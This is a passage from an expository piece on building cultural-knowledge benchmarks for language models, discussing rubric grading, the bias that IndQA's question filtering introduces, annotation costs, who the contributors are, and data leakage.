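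Models answer in free text. For each question, an expert lists what a good answer should include or avoid and assigns points to each criterion. A grading model then checks the answer against each criterion. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 70%.

Grading with a rubric can give credit for partial knowledge, but it can also count one fact twice. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) had human graders score eight models' answers on four criteria. The scores for depth and truth of cultural knowledge were nearly identical because each question depended on one checkable fact. The study also compares the human scores with those of an automated judge, Gemini 2.0, as evidence of the limits of automatic grading. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the eight models, but self-grading doesn't explain its lead, because the human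 graders gave it knowledge scores five times as high as the next best model's.

OpenAI tested each draft question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed. This leaves room for models to improve, but it biases comparisons with other companies' models.

Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, and models A and B each answer 600 correctly. B's 600 include 150 of the 400 that A got wrong. If the builder keeps only those 400, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%, although they did equally well on the full set of drafts. A's company then releases a successor that can answer everything A could, plus 100 more of the drafts. The successor scores 25% on the test and ranks behind B, although it would answer 700 of the original drafts correctly, compared with B's 600.

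OpenAI's rule is milder than this because it keeps a question if most of its models fail it, so each model can still get some right. OpenAI acknowledges that the selection could disadvantage all its models. Because any bias would run against OpenAI's models, a lead for one of them on IndQA would be more convincing than a lead for a competitor's model.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within one family of models, and reports that its own models have improved significantly but still have substantial room to improve. Question selection also affects this use. OpenAI used GPT-4o to help select the questions, which makes its score artificially low, but used GPT-5 to filter only some of them. Part of any rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore appear even if the two models had equal knowledge. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language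 has different questions, whereas BLEnD's shared templates allow that comparison.

Scores on single-country benchmarks can go out of date quickly. On *PUMA* (August 2026), a Polish benchmark of images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 61.7% and Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0%.

### Cost, coverage and errors

People produce far fewer items than pipelines do, and cover far fewer groups:

| Collection | Groups | Size | Human checking |
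|---|---|---|---|
| MANGO | About 11,000 labels | 167,396 assertions | A sample of 300 |
| CultureAtlas | 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups | 10,000 test items | Small samples from each step |
| *CulturalBench* | 45 regions | 1,696 questions | Five people per question |
| BLEnD (Myung and colleagues) | 16 places | 500 questions per place | Five people answer, one or two review |
| IndQA (OpenAI) | One country, 12 languages | 2,278 questions | Expert authors and peer review |

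By a rough estimate, a finished CulturalBench question costs around $4 to write and check, assuming writers earn $12 an hour and checkers earn the 6 cents per judgement that MANGO's raters earned. In the pilot, contributors spent about seven minutes on a question without the AI assistant and ten minutes with it, because the assistant's hints led them to revise more. Only one draft in 2.1 was kept, so each finished question took 15 to 21 minutes of writing. It also took about nine individual checks, including those on questions that failed. A CulturalBench question is about 6,000 times as expensive as one of MANGO's summarised assertions, which cost less than a tenth of a cent each.

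The extra money pays for checking as much as for writing. At least 43% of the questions that reached CulturalBench's checkers failed, although people had written them about their own cultures. By comparison, judges failed about 7% of the true statements they sampled from CultureAtlas and 8% of the false ones. That doesn't make the Wikipedia pipeline more accurate, because the standards are so different. Suppose 80% of the people in a region would choose the right answer to a perfectly good question. The chance that at least four out of five checkers choose it is

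$$5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.74,$$

so the rule would discard about a quarter of such questions. Those it discards will often be about customs that vary within a country. Many questions about Wales failed because people elsewhere in Britain didn't know the answers, and the researchers had to send them to Welsh checkers.

In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question was given by an average of 3.16 out of five people, so the typical question would fail CulturalBench's rule. Free-text answers naturally vary more than choices among four options, but CulturalBench also removes questions on which people disagree too much, while BLEnD accepts every answer. BLEnD's answer key therefore includes mistakes made by only one person, and CulturalBench may omit real customs that only a minority follows.

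### Five people speaking for a country

For eight of its 16 places, BLEnD relies on the same five people for every question. The five Ethiopians were all men, four of them with master's degrees, and the five people from Assam were all women. Every participant from Azerbaijan and West Java was under 30, and three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some groups came from a single locality and that so few people may not represent a country.

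CulturalBench draws on more people, but it recruited them through Prolific and included only regions with at least ten active workers there. Bangladesh, a country of about 170 million people, had fewer than 30. Recruiting through a platform favours cultures with many online workers, much as extraction favours cultures with many web pages. More than two-thirds of the North African participants were under 30, and about half were students. People who do paid surveys in English probably know their country's online culture better than its village customs.

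Paid contributors may also look things up. Those working on both benchmarks were told not to search the web, and BLEnD's workers were told not to use ChatGPT either. But they were also warned that overusing "I don't know" could get their work rejected, which gives an unsure worker a reason to search. The risk is greatest in groups that know the fewest answers. Northern Nigerians answered "I don't know" 1.91 times per question on average, compared with 0.42 for South Koreans. An answer copied from a chatbot would bring back the circularity of model-written tests, and a reviewer could hardly detect it in a reply of one or two words.

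A benchmark item written from memory can still overlap with web text. Many travel sites describe Singapore's tissue packets, so a model may have been trained on those descriptions even though the contributor copied nothing. Overlap should be lower for answers like "chips".

Benchmark questions can leak into training data once they are public. BLEnD has been online since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues left the original sets out of their main results because developers may since have trained models on them. The new sets are now public too, so they will also need replacing. Leakage was also a risk while CulturalBench was being written, because every draft passed through OpenAI's models. The researchers used a setting that barred the company from training on the data.

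### Letting local people correct what a pipeline proposes

A mixed design uses people only for work that software does badly. Chakraborty and colleagues found 13 systems with people in the loop. In most of them, people supplied cultural expertise by judging or correcting output, providing seed examples, or trying to make a model fail.

The share of items people reject depends heavily on the material. Annotators skipped about a fifth of the pictures from CANDLE's pages, whereas reviewers who kept only country-specific items would reject about 87% of GPT-4o's Arabic assertions about Egypt. Ousidhoum and colleagues had local people check automatically assembled multiple-choice questions and flag any with more than one right answer, but they report no rejection rate.

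Checking a pipeline's proposals can cost less than writing items from scratch, even when raters reject most of them. If three ratings cost 18 cents, as they did for MANGO, and raters accept 80% of the items, each accepted item costs about 23 cents. If they accept only 13.4%, as with the Egyptian assertions, each costs $1.34, which is still a third of the estimate for CulturalBench. But the saving applies only to customs that the pipeline can propose, and SCALE's pipeline missed many items that local contributors named.

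Another approach is to reuse existing questions and pay people only for answers, as the 2026 extension of BLEnD largely did. Each new place then needs about 2,500 answers, five for each of 500 questions. That is manageable for a few dozen places, but covering all 2,557 groups in CultureAtlas would take about 6.4 million answers. Some of those groups, such as the Hittites, also have no living members who could answer.

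People who see a model's draft first may settle for correcting it, as the VideoNorms researchers feared. A builder could instead ask each person to name a few customs from memory before showing them the extracted list. Their answers would include some customs the pipeline missed, and the share already on the list would give a rough measure of the list's coverage.
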